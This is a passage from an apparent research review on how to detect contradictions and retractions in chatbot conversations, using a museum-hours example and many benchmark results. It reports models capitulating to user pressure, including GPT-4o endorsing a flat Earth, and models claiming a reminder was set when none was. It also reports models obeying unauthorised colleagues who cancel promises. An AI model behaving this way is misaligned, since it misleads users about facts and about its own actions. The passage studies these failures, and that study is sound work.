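| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Given only the claims, GPT-5 found just 15% of the contradictions. The fifth view's example of the two brothers helps explain why. VISTA replaces "he" with "the assistant's brother" without recording whether this is the brother from an earlier claim or another one, so the claims lose what the second view calls a shared discourse referent.

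A record could keep that link by giving the brother an identifier when the speaker first mentions him and reusing it later. Lewis and colleagues instead let the model reread the dialogue, so their results don't show how well a record with identifiers would do by itself. The store may also have lacked some relevant claims, because these dialogues have no reference document to verify the claims against.

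The record combined with the dialogue beat the plain judge on three of the five models by F1 and on four by accuracy. The two measures give different results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose plain judge reported a contradiction in most dialogues. Doing so produces a high F1 when half the dialogues contain a contradiction, but the judge was right only 53% of the time, compared with 58% for the record. For GPT-5, the plain judge did better on both measures. Its lead in accuracy was 17 dialogues out of 500, and Lewis and colleagues report no significance test for it.

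Some of VISTA's lead over the judge may come from better prompting rather than the record, because VISTA's prompts also contain worked examples. In a separate test, where DeepSeek-V3 had to find unsupported turns, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 70.2% when the researchers removed the examples, but didn't change when they removed the stored claims.

A cleaner test runs the same pipeline with and without the claims stored from earlier turns. Removing those claims lowered F1 by more than 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, by about 5 for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, and by only 1 for GPT-5. Weaker models seem to need the earlier claims listed for them, whereas GPT-5 could find them in the dialogue. GPT-5 ran with default or low reasoning settings, and newer models have since surpassed it, so a record like VISTA's would probably help the best current models even less on dialogues of this kind.

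### How many warnings would be right?

As the fifth view showed for the plain judge, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings when contradictions are rare. The same is true of the record. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are contradictory, $r$ the share of those that a detector finds, and $f$ the share of consistent cases that it wrongly flags. Then:

$$\text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

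With the record and the dialogue, GPT-5 found 216 of the 250 contradictions and wrongly flagged about 36 of the 250 consistent dialogues, so $r = 0.864$ and $f = 0.144$. If 1% of 10,000 cases were contradictory, this detector would raise about 86 correct warnings and 1,426 false ones, so about 6% of its warnings would be right. The plain judge would raise about 87 correct warnings and 792 false ones, so about 10% would be right. For half of its warnings to be right, the detector with the record would need its false-alarm rate to fall from 14% of consistent cases to less than 0.9%.

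This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often a museum chatbot contradicts itself. In VISTA's annotated sample, 0.9% of claims were contradicted. But the students compared the claims with a document, and the researchers deliberately included 20 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3 had found contradictions.

The false alarm rate also depends on the material. Of those 888 annotated claims, VISTA with GPT-5 labelled 28 as contradicted, and 6 of those labels (21%) were right. The other 22 were false alarms, which is 2.5% of the claims that were not contradicted. The set had only eight real contradictions, too few to say much about how many the system would find, but the earlier figure of 14% may well be too pessimistic for ordinary conversations.

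### A ledger of story facts

The benchmark for interactive stories in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had far fewer false alarms. Language models narrated stories based on 100 film synopses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash played a character who tried to get around the plot. In a separate role as auditor, Gemini also kept a ledger of the facts established so far. If the narrator locks a door, the auditor adds that fact, and if someone later unlocks the door, the auditor marks the fact as negated but keeps it in the ledger. Each new reply must fit the facts still in force and the rules of the plot. When the auditor finds a conflict, a second check must confirm it before the story ends.

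The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in 42% of stories. Depending on the narrator, 40% to 68% of stories ended with a conflict over facts, such as a character who is on a bridge and then, without explanation, in a doorway.

Experts reviewed 100 stories narrated by GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four of the flagged conflicts, all borderline cases where a fact might have changed or a character might have learned something new. The stories averaged about 25 turns, and each ended at its first confirmed conflict. Four false alarms in roughly 2,500 turns is a rate of about 0.16%. If a chatbot detector had the same rate and found only half of the contradictions, about three-quarters of its warnings would be correct even if only 1% of cases were contradictory.

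It isn't clear that the ledger produced these results, because Ma and colleagues tried three models as auditors but didn't try an auditor that read only the transcript. The second check may have removed most of the false alarms, and a developer could add one to a transcript-only auditor too. The experts' review also provides little evidence about conflicts that the auditor missed.

A record also did little to prevent these conflicts. GPT-4o-mini had conflicts over facts in 59% of stories with a structured memory and 60% without it. But with the memory, its stories lasted 30 turns instead of 22, so it went longer before making a mistake.

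### A graph checked by fixed rules

A developer can also take the language model out of the checking step. In *SKG-Eval*, a model only converts each turn into triples, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism), and labels them. The labels record whether the triple is a statement, advice or a hypothetical, and whether the subject could have several values for that relation at once. The triples form a graph, with the things mentioned as nodes and the claims as links. The program merges nodes whose names are close in meaning.

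Fixed rules then compare each new link with earlier links at the same node, except those the user has asked to change. The rules check for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", numbers that differ, and different values for something that can have only one. When a rule finds a conflict, the program reports the two claims, the rule and a confidence score, which gives a developer much more to inspect than a judge's verdict alone.

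The system's average F1 was 79.8, compared with 60.4 for the GPT-4o judge with the history. But the researchers designed their six test conversations around the kinds of contradiction that the rules cover. When they switched off the negation rule, F1 on negated claims fell from 89 to 41, below the judge's 62. Without the number rule, F1 on numerical conflicts fell from 71 to 49, about the same as the judge's 47. So the rules work on the cases they were written for, but the test doesn't show how many contradictions in ordinary conversations take those forms.

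In the museum conversation, the rules could catch "closed on Mondays" followed by "open on Mondays" if the extractor interpreted "You're right, it is" correctly and the program's list of opposites included "closed" and "open". They would miss the contradiction about the café even with the background rule in the graph. The program compares only two links at a time, and it compares new links only with those from earlier turns, but all three claims about the museum and its café are in the model's first answer.

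The rules may also be too sensitive. In one of the paper's worked examples, a remark that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source follows claims about skipping breakfast. The remark scores 0.55 for logical coherence. Under the paper's rule, any score below 0.60 is a confirmed contradiction and fails the turn, but the example treats the turn as a pass.

Cost is a better argument for this design. Checking 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge, which has to reread a growing history at each turn. The program also always produces the same scores from the same triples. But a language model still extracts the triples, and the paper lists fragmented extraction and ambiguous names among the most common causes of failure.

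### When the record is wrong or the model ignores it

Having a chatbot keep its own record can make its replies worse. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in 240 conversations where users added, changed and withdrew instructions, such as a word limit. Before each reply, the model had to write out which instructions were in force and which the user had withdrawn. Its record was correct 0.3% of the time. The model followed 59% of the current instructions, down from 79% without the record, and completed 9% of conversations without a mistake, down from 28%.

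These records contain the user's instructions, not the model's assertions, so they are only indirect evidence about contradictions. Listing its own claims might be easier for a museum chatbot. But the results after training suggest that a model can keep an accurate record of any kind and still not act on it. The trained model wrote the correct state in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of instructions, yet it obeyed withdrawn instructions more than twice as often as the untrained model. The rate fell below the untrained model's only after Varshney and Yadav added a further round of training that specifically penalised obeying withdrawn instructions.

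They also gave the untrained model a perfect record. When the record listed the withdrawn instructions under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the model's replies matched 38% of those instructions. When it listed only the current instructions, the replies matched 15% of the withdrawn ones. A detector needs to store withdrawn claims, but a developer who shows the record to the chatbot should probably leave them out.

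*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* also reports replies that conflict with the record. Four models worked on scheduling, seating and logic puzzles, with new constraints added at each turn. Keeping a ledger of the constraints alone slightly lowered the accuracy of two models. Accuracy rose by 2 to 16 percentage points when a program also checked the ledger and the answer and returned any errors to the model. Of the errors that remained, 98–100% were answers that violated a consistent ledger.

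A record can also state a claim with more certainty than the conversation supports. For example, a program might store "The website lists Monday as closed" as "The museum is closed on Mondays", and later report a contradiction that the model never made. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies memory entries that turn hearsay into fact in this way. When a language model judged entries from a real extractor, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had marked as misleading. Its explanations show that it checked whether the core claim was still there and overlooked the missing qualification. A stronger judge did better, but not as well as the paper's dedicated checking program. However, that program did much worse than the judge on deliberately tricky wording.

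### A comparison with newer models

*TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) compared a record with the full transcript, using more recent models. The models answered questions about long conversations between investors, who revise their figures and change their positions. For each speaker, the record keeps the current value of every figure and its earlier values with their dates. The table shows accuracy on the 301 questions designed to be hard for memory systems, both averaged over four types of question and for the type that asks about revised figures.

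| Model answering the questions | All four types: record | All four types: transcript | Revised figures: record | Revised figures: transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.9% | 71.1% | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with reasoning | 76.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

This resembles the pattern in VISTA's results. The record helped the model that did worse with the transcript, while the model that reasoned before answering did better with the transcript overall. However, the record still did slightly better on revised figures, the type closest to tracking commitments, and it used about a quarter as much text. The full conversations were only about 10,000 tokens long, and a record might help more in conversations several times that length.

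Dokme and Heck found that long transcripts can cause trouble partly because models may return to relying on a value the user has since changed. In their booking conversations, they measured how much eight models relied on a statement of a value by blocking the models from using the place where the user had made it. Just after a user changed a value, all eight relied more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four relied more on the old statement. Relying on the old statement is bad for a booking assistant, but a contradiction detector needs access to both.

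TrackMem also gives a practical reason to keep a separate list for each speaker. When Cheung and colleagues put the system into an investment assistant, it recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's commitments. It now stores a figure for the user only if the user states or adopts it. With the opposite fault, a museum chatbot's record would list the user's mistakes as the chatbot's commitments.

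### What would settle the matter

None of these studies changes only the record while using a leading model on ordinary conversations. An experiment that did so would give one model the same prompts, examples and computing budget in four conditions:

- the transcript alone
- the transcript and a record written by a model
- the transcript and a record written by people
- the record written by people, without the transcript

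The conversations should vary in length, and some should contain contradictions that take three or more claims to produce. Researchers could plant some of these contradictions, much as *RankJudge* plants flaws in its test of 21 judges. In each pair of conversations, one has a single flaw in a single turn, such as a later answer that changes a qualification made earlier. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A contradiction detector should also have to name all the claims that clash, so that it gets no credit for a lucky guess.

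The experiment would need far more consistent conversations than VISTA's 250. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 250 conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, most of its warnings would be wrong if only 1% of conversations contained a contradiction. With 3,000 consistent conversations and no false alarms, the upper limit would be about 0.1%.

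If the model-written record beat the transcript alone, developers would have a good reason to build one. If only the human-written record did, they should work on extraction first. If a human-written record did well without the transcript, that would show that VISTA had trouble with claims alone because its store left information out. If neither record helped, even in long conversations, the fifth view would be right about detection, and the reasons to keep a separate record would be that it costs less and is easy for developers to inspect and correct.

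## Can a contradiction be told from a change of mind?

The model's last line, "You're right, it is," could either remove "closed" from its list of commitments or only add "open". As explained under the third view, the model is coherent again in the first case but has contradicted itself in the second. Even a complete record and a perfect solver would not be enough to determine which happened.

To count the reply as a retraction, a program needs some sign that the model has taken back its first answer, beyond the conflict between the two. The museum can't be open on Mondays if the first answer was true, but any claim that conflicts with an earlier one implies that the earlier one is false. If that were enough to withdraw the earlier claim, nobody could ever contradict themselves.

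### Corrections in conversation

The clearest sign of a change of mind is in the speaker's wording. A revision is marked if the speaker's words show that it replaces an earlier claim, as in "I was wrong earlier. The museum is open on Mondays." It is unmarked if the speaker just makes the new claim, as in "The museum is open on Mondays, so come any day." "You're right, it is" falls in between, because the model agrees with the user without saying that its own first answer was wrong.

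The reply's position in the conversation is another clue. In conversation analysis, repair is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) divides repair into a source of trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and a solution. In the museum conversation, these would be the claim that the museum is closed, the user's "I thought the museum was open on Mondays", and the model's reply. People generally prefer to let speakers fix their own statements, and the user's indirect remark gives the model a chance to do so.

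This supports reading the reply as a retraction. The user has just brought up Monday opening, so a few words can be enough to correct the earlier claim. If the model had output "The museum is open on Mondays" ten turns later, in answer to a question about parking, there would be much less reason to read it as a retraction.

But people also start repairs over correct statements, so the sequence shows that the model's claim was questioned, not that the model had a good reason to drop it.

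### Three questions about a reversal

When a new claim conflicts with an old one, a program could check whether the speaker acknowledged the old claim, whether anyone gave a reason for the change, and whether the speaker adjusted the claims that depended on the old one. The table applies these three checks to four possible replies, assuming the model's first answer also advised the user to come on Tuesday.

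| Reply | Old claim acknowledged? | Reason given? | Advice adjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, it is." | Only by implication | Only the user's old belief | No |
| "Sorry, I was wrong. It's open on Mondays." | Yes | Only the user's old belief | No |
| "The website lists Monday hours, so it's open." | No | Yes | No |
| "I said it was closed, but the website lists Monday hours. You can come on Monday after all." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

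A developer should score acknowledgement, reason and adjustment separately, because they identify different faults. Acknowledgement determines whether the model has contradicted itself, since a speaker who openly withdraws a claim no longer holds it. The reason determines whether the change was justified. The adjustment shows whether the model also revised what depended on the old claim, which a program can check only if it has a record of those dependencies.

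The apology in the second row is therefore not a self-contradiction, but a museum would still want to know that its chatbot gave up a claim because a visitor remembered something different. The third reply has a good reason for the change but doesn't withdraw the old claim, so a mild warning about the missing acknowledgement would be enough.

A reason also has to bear on the claim. "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" is weak evidence, whereas "It's Monday and I'm standing in the entrance hall" is strong. If the model says it rechecked the website, the program can check the log to see whether the model opened the page.

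### Models that give way

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Fifty of them test whether a model stays consistent with its earlier replies, which the paper calls self-coherence. In one, a model explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later mentions that it is connected and asks whether choosing a book is all that's left. Most of the leading models said yes and left out registration.

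The user in this example assumes something that conflicts with the model's instructions, without challenging the model. If the model agrees, it fails the first two parts of the test, because it doesn't mention its earlier instruction and has no reason to drop it. Agreeing isn't quite a logical contradiction, since the user might have registered the device without saying so, and a careful reply would ask whether they had.

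Human raters passed 13.64% of the self-coherence replies from GPT-4o and from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the lowest rate, and 45.45% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest. These are 2024 models. The researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of the six models they tested had failed, so the scores show that the failure was common in difficult cases but don't measure how often it happened in ordinary use.

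A later spoken version, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues' *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), left out contrived attempts to trick the model and looked for cases where it contradicted itself "without justification". The best self-coherence score was 54.22%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 40.96%. Across the benchmark, self-coherence fell from 33.3% in shorter conversations to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes of user speech. Its conversations differ from those in the text benchmark, so the scores don't show whether models have improved since then.

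Research on direct challenges is older. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues published the FlipFlop experiment, in which models performed worse after being challenged with questions such as "Are you sure?" Lachenmaier and colleagues recently ran a similar test with five models and more than 5,000 maths problems, about half of which had no answer. After each answer, the researchers asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that answer was correct, or suggested 36, which was never the right answer. The table shows the results for the solvable problems, with ranges covering the three kinds of challenge.

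| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Llama 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes, but it also dropped a large share of its right answers. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of right answers the model keeps, and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects. After a challenge, its accuracy is:

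$$ak + (1-a)c$$

The DeepSeek model initially got 95% of its answers right. Asking "Are you sure?" would lower its accuracy to about $0.95 \times 0.566 + 0.05 \times 0.66$, or 57%. GPT-4o's accuracy would stay at about 97%, almost entirely because it rarely changed a right answer. The correction rates are less certain because most of the models made few mistakes on these problems; Claude's are based on only about 50 wrong answers.

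These results show that mild pressure affects models differently. Keeping an answer under pressure isn't a sign of good judgment, since GPT-4o also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers. The study compared only the answers before and after the challenge, so it doesn't show how often the replies mentioned the change.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* found that every model it tested gave way under stronger pressure. The challenges targeted five basic facts, including that the Earth is round and that two plus two is four. The models from October 2025 gave way to appeals to friendship and trust. Some from February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave way to arguments that a model can't verify what it learned in training. The researchers counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in even one of five runs, and they don't report how often models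 gave way.

None of these challenges included evidence about the fact in question. The argument about training applies as much to "the Earth is flat" as to "the Earth is round", so at most it could justify suspending judgment about both, not switching from one to the other. When a model gave way, it could instead have kept its claim and admitted that it had no answer to the argument.

The study counts a model as giving way whether it endorses the falsehood or openly suspends judgment. A contradiction detector should distinguish these cases. A model that says it no longer takes a position on the Earth's shape has withdrawn its claim and isn't contradicting itself, even if its reason for withdrawing the claim is bad.

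One of the study's conversations is a hard case for the three-part test. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat after a user asked it to trust the user's judgment over its own. It then described horizons as boundaries and the sun as circling overhead like a lamp. The model had thoroughly adjusted its related claims to fit a flat Earth, but it had no evidence that the Earth is flat. A program that looked only for a coherent new story would mistake this for a well-considered revision. The researchers note that the model may also have been reasoning from a supposition, in which case the story wouldn't be one of its commitments.

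### Models that hold on to a mistake

The opposite failure is to keep a claim after the conversation has undermined it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that fit in one message and revealed the details over several turns. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, so a model that answers immediately has to guess the other details.

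The 39% drop in performance mentioned in the first section comes from this study and is an average over 15 models and six kinds of task. Models did almost as well as with the original instructions when they received all the reworded pieces in one message, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. Models often guessed missing details, attempted a full answer too early, and then kept relying on that answer after later messages had shown it to be wrong. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn recovered only 15–20% of the loss.

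In the museum conversation, this would happen if a user asked when to visit and the model assumed the trip was this week, planned around the winter hours, and kept that plan after the user said the trip was in July. Each reply would agree with the one before, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong.

Newer models have the same problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks from Laban and Hayashi's collection. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several turns, a relative drop of about 40%. Comparison with the earlier study is limited because the two scored conversations differently and the newer one used only four of the six kinds of task.

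They also had users propose a change and then accept or reject it. For example, a user buying four bags might suggest two, then decide to stay with four. Accuracy fell by another 5.6 percentage points when the user accepted the change and 8.1 when the user rejected it, although a rejected change leaves the task unchanged. The wrong answers often contained the rejected or replaced detail. Some of this happened even when the whole exchange was in one message, so the models' difficulty wasn't only with keeping track of turns.

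These experiments concern changes to the user's instructions, so they show only indirectly how models treat their own withdrawn claims. But they show why a developer shouldn't train a model simply to agree with what it said before. In the formula above, a reward for consistency pushes $k$ towards 1 and $c$ towards 0, which freezes accuracy at $a$. This does little harm when first answers are nearly always right, but more when they are often wrong. GPT-4o would keep its wrong answers to 3% of the solvable maths problems and its inappropriate responses to 59% of the problems with no answer. Early answers in a conversation are often guesses, so a model most needs to be free to revise those.

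A model's confidence can also become less reliable when the model builds on its own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy over five turns. For GPT-5.2, the gap nearly doubled when the model built on its earlier answers, but generally shrank when it answered the question independently each time. Rewarding agreement with earlier answers could plausibly make this worse.

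Rewarding open retractions could teach a model to apologise whenever a user objects. A better reward would depend on whether the conversation contained a good reason to change. It would penalise a model for dropping "closed" when the user only asks "Are you sure?" and for keeping it after the user sends a photograph of the new opening hours.

### Who can authorise a change

Existing trackers mostly don't assess why a claim changed. The runtime verifier would log many self-contradictions as routine updates, as the fourth view showed. *SKG-Eval* exempts only changes the user asked for. Its filter searches the user's message for words such as "change", "replace" and "instead", then leaves the affected claims out of the comparison.

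In the paper's example, a user who is launching a coffee brand asks the model to change the slogan from one about energy to one about relaxing. The filter stops the program from reporting the new slogan as a contradiction. One of the six test conversations covers this case, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for the filter. The paper's algorithm rebuilds the list of exempt claims at each turn, so the program could compare the old slogan again at the next turn unless it keeps the lasting mark described in the appendix.

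The filter works for slogans because the user is entitled to choose one, but a user can't decide a museum's opening hours. If the user wrote "Change your answer, the museum is open on Mondays" and the model complied, the filter would exempt a reversal that nobody had justified. If the model instead checked the website and openly corrected itself, the program could flag the correction as a contradiction, because the filter doesn't detect the model's own retractions.

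Promises raise the question of authority most directly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) studies assistants that several coworkers share. In a typical scenario, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once a meeting's agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from the promise, so a manager can't do so just by outranking her.

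The models often followed the most recent message, whoever sent it. Without a policy on releases, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases after a colleague directly cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models did as the colleague said in 67% to 100% of cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, still carried out the promise in 69% of cases after Alice herself had directly cancelled it.

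Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, which nearly stopped four of them from acting on cancelled promises. But without a rule about who could release a promise, the models recorded 42–85% of unauthorised messages as releases. For gpt-6-luna, accuracy was 49% with the rule alone, 43% with the ledger alone and 83% with both. Similarly, a developer who builds a record of a model's claims should expect it to treat capitulations the same way as corrections unless the program has a rule about what counts as a valid change.

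The same rule doesn't work for every entry, though. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone may supply evidence about a fact, whatever their standing, but that the assistant should check the evidence before dropping a promise. The table extends this to a museum chatbot.

| What the model has put forward | What justifies a change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that is the user's to decide | The user's word | "Let's make it Wednesday instead." |
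| A promise | Release by the person it was made to, or by someone authorised | "You don't need to send me the tickets." |
| A factual claim | Evidence, from anyone | A photograph of the opening hours |

The user can't release the model from the claim "The museum is closed on Mondays" the way Alice can release it from a promise. Only the model can withdraw the claim, though the user can give a reason for withdrawing it.

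### Labelled data that would settle the question

No study described here has people label whether a model withdrew its earlier claim, had a reason, and followed the change through. Researchers could collect such labels by adapting Chen and colleagues' design, in which conversations are identical until the user accepts or rejects a change. For factual claims, they could split a conversation at the user's challenge, so that the user only expresses doubt in one version, gives good evidence in another, and gives misleading evidence in a third. The model's first claim should be right in half of the conversations.

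Current models should write the replies, since Sato and colleagues found that contradictions written by people were a poor guide to the ones chatbots produce. Several annotators would then answer the three questions separately and say whether the old claim still stands. They should do this before learning the museum's real hours, because they may otherwise be more willing to see a retraction when the new claim is true.

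Specific questions may also make the labeling easier to automate. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues asked language models to judge the self-coherence conversations as a whole, the models agreed with human raters only 31% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the models answered a yes/no question that a person had written about the final reply. Three standard questions might help less, because the person who wrote the yes/no question had already found the clash.

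Researchers could add a test that doesn't depend on annotators' impressions. After the model's reply, they would copy the conversation into a separate branch, as Luo and colleagues did in their guessing game, and ask the model there to plan the week. If the plan avoids Monday on the grounds that the museum is closed, the change of mind didn't last, even though the model apologized.

If annotators agreed on whether replies like "You're right, it is" retract an earlier claim, developers could train a detector to recognise implicit retractions. If they agreed only when the user had supplied evidence, the detector would have to assess the evidence as well as the wording. If they disagreed even then, it would be more honest to report an unacknowledged change and ask the model which claim it stands by. That prompt should quote both claims neutrally, because asking only "Are you sure?" could make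 some models abandon the correct one.

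## Do a person and a language model share a context at all?

The third view puts claims on the model's own list, which assumes that users can hold the model to them. It also assumes that the hearer accepts or rejects each claim. Both assumptions come from conversations between people, and critics doubt that they apply to chats with a model.

### Whether a model can answer for a claim

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which speakers take responsibility to one another for what they assert. Someone who asserts that the museum is closed on Mondays also becomes committed to what follows from it, for example that a Monday visit would be wasted. Others may ask what entitles the speaker to the claim, and a speaker with no answer loses that entitlement. Each participant keeps score of what everyone is committed and entitled to.

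Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no place in this game. People judge whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. If a chatbot outputs "closed" and later "open", a visitor can judge that one answer is wrong, but on Fenoglio's view the model hasn't broken a commitment, because it never made one. Making the model more capable wouldn't change this, because Fenoglio compares standing in a practice to a position rather than an ability. No test of a model's behaviour could therefore show that it has this standing, although future institutions might conceivably confer it.

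Other sceptics think the model itself lacks something. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, argues that a speaker must care how others assess what they say. When Piwek challenged two chatbots on the product of two large numbers, Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, and GPT-4o offered to recompute every time. Piwek thought both responses suitable for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cares. The tests, from July 2024, were informal, and a conscientious person might also offer to recompute.

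*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models can't be cooperative speakers or make assertions, because they can't have a certain kind of respect for people. When an assertion passes on knowledge, the speaker has typically considered what the hearer wants to find out and tried to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. Hearers who benefit from it owe it in return, since otherwise they would be free-riding. But people don't owe language models this respect, so Almotahari concludes that the models can't have it for people.

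Someone convinced that a model does take users' aims into account could reverse the argument and conclude that people owe it something. Almotahari also uses "assertion" narrowly, for a particular way of passing on knowledge, and allows that others might apply the word to a wider range of declarative speech. A contradiction detector has to cover that wider range.

### Commitments that nobody bears

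If the model can't answer for its claims, perhaps its makers or owners can. Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for these people or companies. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this view for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through a voice assistant and receives socks, the company owes the customer an apology.

Löhr thinks the proxy account fails for ordinary conversation. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays has an obligation to you in particular that this is true. Suppose a manufacturer sells a home assistant as still learning, and the assistant wrongly tells its owner that the sun is shining. Löhr considers it inappropriate to resent the manufacturer, because it warned that the assistant would make mistakes and can't control each sentence. The assistant doesn't seem able to take responsibility either.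 This leaves an obligation that nobody bears, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. We must then either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, as Löhr prefers, or admit that we have no language for what they do.

This example depends on a product that keeps learning after the sale. A museum that puts a chatbot on its own website has chosen the system, knows the opening hours and can correct a wrong answer, so a visitor who is told the wrong hours can reasonably complain to the museum. The visitor has less reason to do so if the answer came from a general-purpose chatbot that has no connection with the museum.

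### What a contradiction detector needs

Even if the sceptics are right, a hearer can still keep score. Fenoglio's own account gives people this job, and a tracker can do it for them by recording which claims a user could hold a speaker to if a person had written the same words. The user needs this record for the same reason Geurts gave for having commitments at all, that people plan around them.

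If page 1 of a printed leaflet lists a museum as closed on Mondays and page 3 advertises a Monday tour, the leaflet contradicts itself, although nobody thinks that paper takes responsibility for anything. In a conversation, later turns can withdraw earlier ones, but a program can identify those withdrawals from the words too. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could settle whether a model has commitments, so the answer can't change what a detector should find in a transcript.

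The detector can also borrow a test from theories of assertion. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, sort these theories by whether they define assertion by its norms, effects, causes or commitments. The philosopher John MacFarlane, whose theory is of the last kind, holds that whoever asserts a claim is committed to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a machine can follow such a norm, and one of them doubts that assertion is a real category. Without settling that question, a program can check whether the model withdraws "closed" after the user sends a photograph of the new opening hours. Fenoglio would fairly object that matching a rule isn't the same as following it, but both produce the same transcript.

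So a tracker needs public words and a rule for attributing claims to whoever produced them, not a theory of machine responsibility. The sceptics' arguments matter more once the tracker has found a contradiction. Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a system with no interests of its own. If they are right, fear of a bad reputation won't keep a chatbot consistent as it might a person, so the developer has to rely on training or on checks before each reply. The responsibility gap is also a reason to decide in advance who will correct the answer and tell the user.

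### Promises a model cannot keep

Promises show how much a program can judge from outside. Suppose the museum chatbot outputs "I'll remind you on Tuesday morning", but it runs only when the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises like this one. They represent a commitment as

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

Here $x$ owes $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases $x$. The definition does not involve beliefs or intentions. The commitment is empty if the chatbot's tools and settings give it no way to carry out $\alpha$ in time, and a program can usually detect this as soon as the chatbot makes the promise.

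A promise may be empty because the chatbot has no tool for the action, because it won't be running at the right moment, or because someone else would have to act, as in "A colleague will call you back." A promised reminder is also worth little if the chatbot has a scheduler but never calls it. If it outputs "Reminder set" without setting one, it has made a false claim about what it has done.

The researchers tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise or a false claim in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Telling the smaller models when they could run cut their failures almost in half where no tool could help. This information made no difference where a scheduler was available,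 and every model sometimes made a promise without the necessary tool call.

These figures don't show how often chatbots make empty promises in practice. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for suitable requests, but none passed their review, because people in those conversations mostly asked for text rather than later actions. The researchers wrote more than half of the requests they used from templates.

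For a tracker, an empty promise resembles the contradiction about the café because both depend on a background premise. "I'll remind you on Tuesday morning" conflicts with the fact that this chatbot can't act between messages, not with any other claim in the conversation. A developer knows that fact for certain, so it is a much safer premise than a rule about cafés.

### How people show that they accept something

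A claim can go on the model's list without the user's help, but it can't enter the common ground that way. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people add to their common ground and called the process grounding. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it well enough for their current purposes. The evidence can be continued attention, a relevant next remark, a nod or "uh-huh", or repeating what the speaker said. If the speaker doesn't get this evidence, they ask for it. People look for stronger evidence when a mistake would cause more trouble, which is why they read telephone numbers back to each other.

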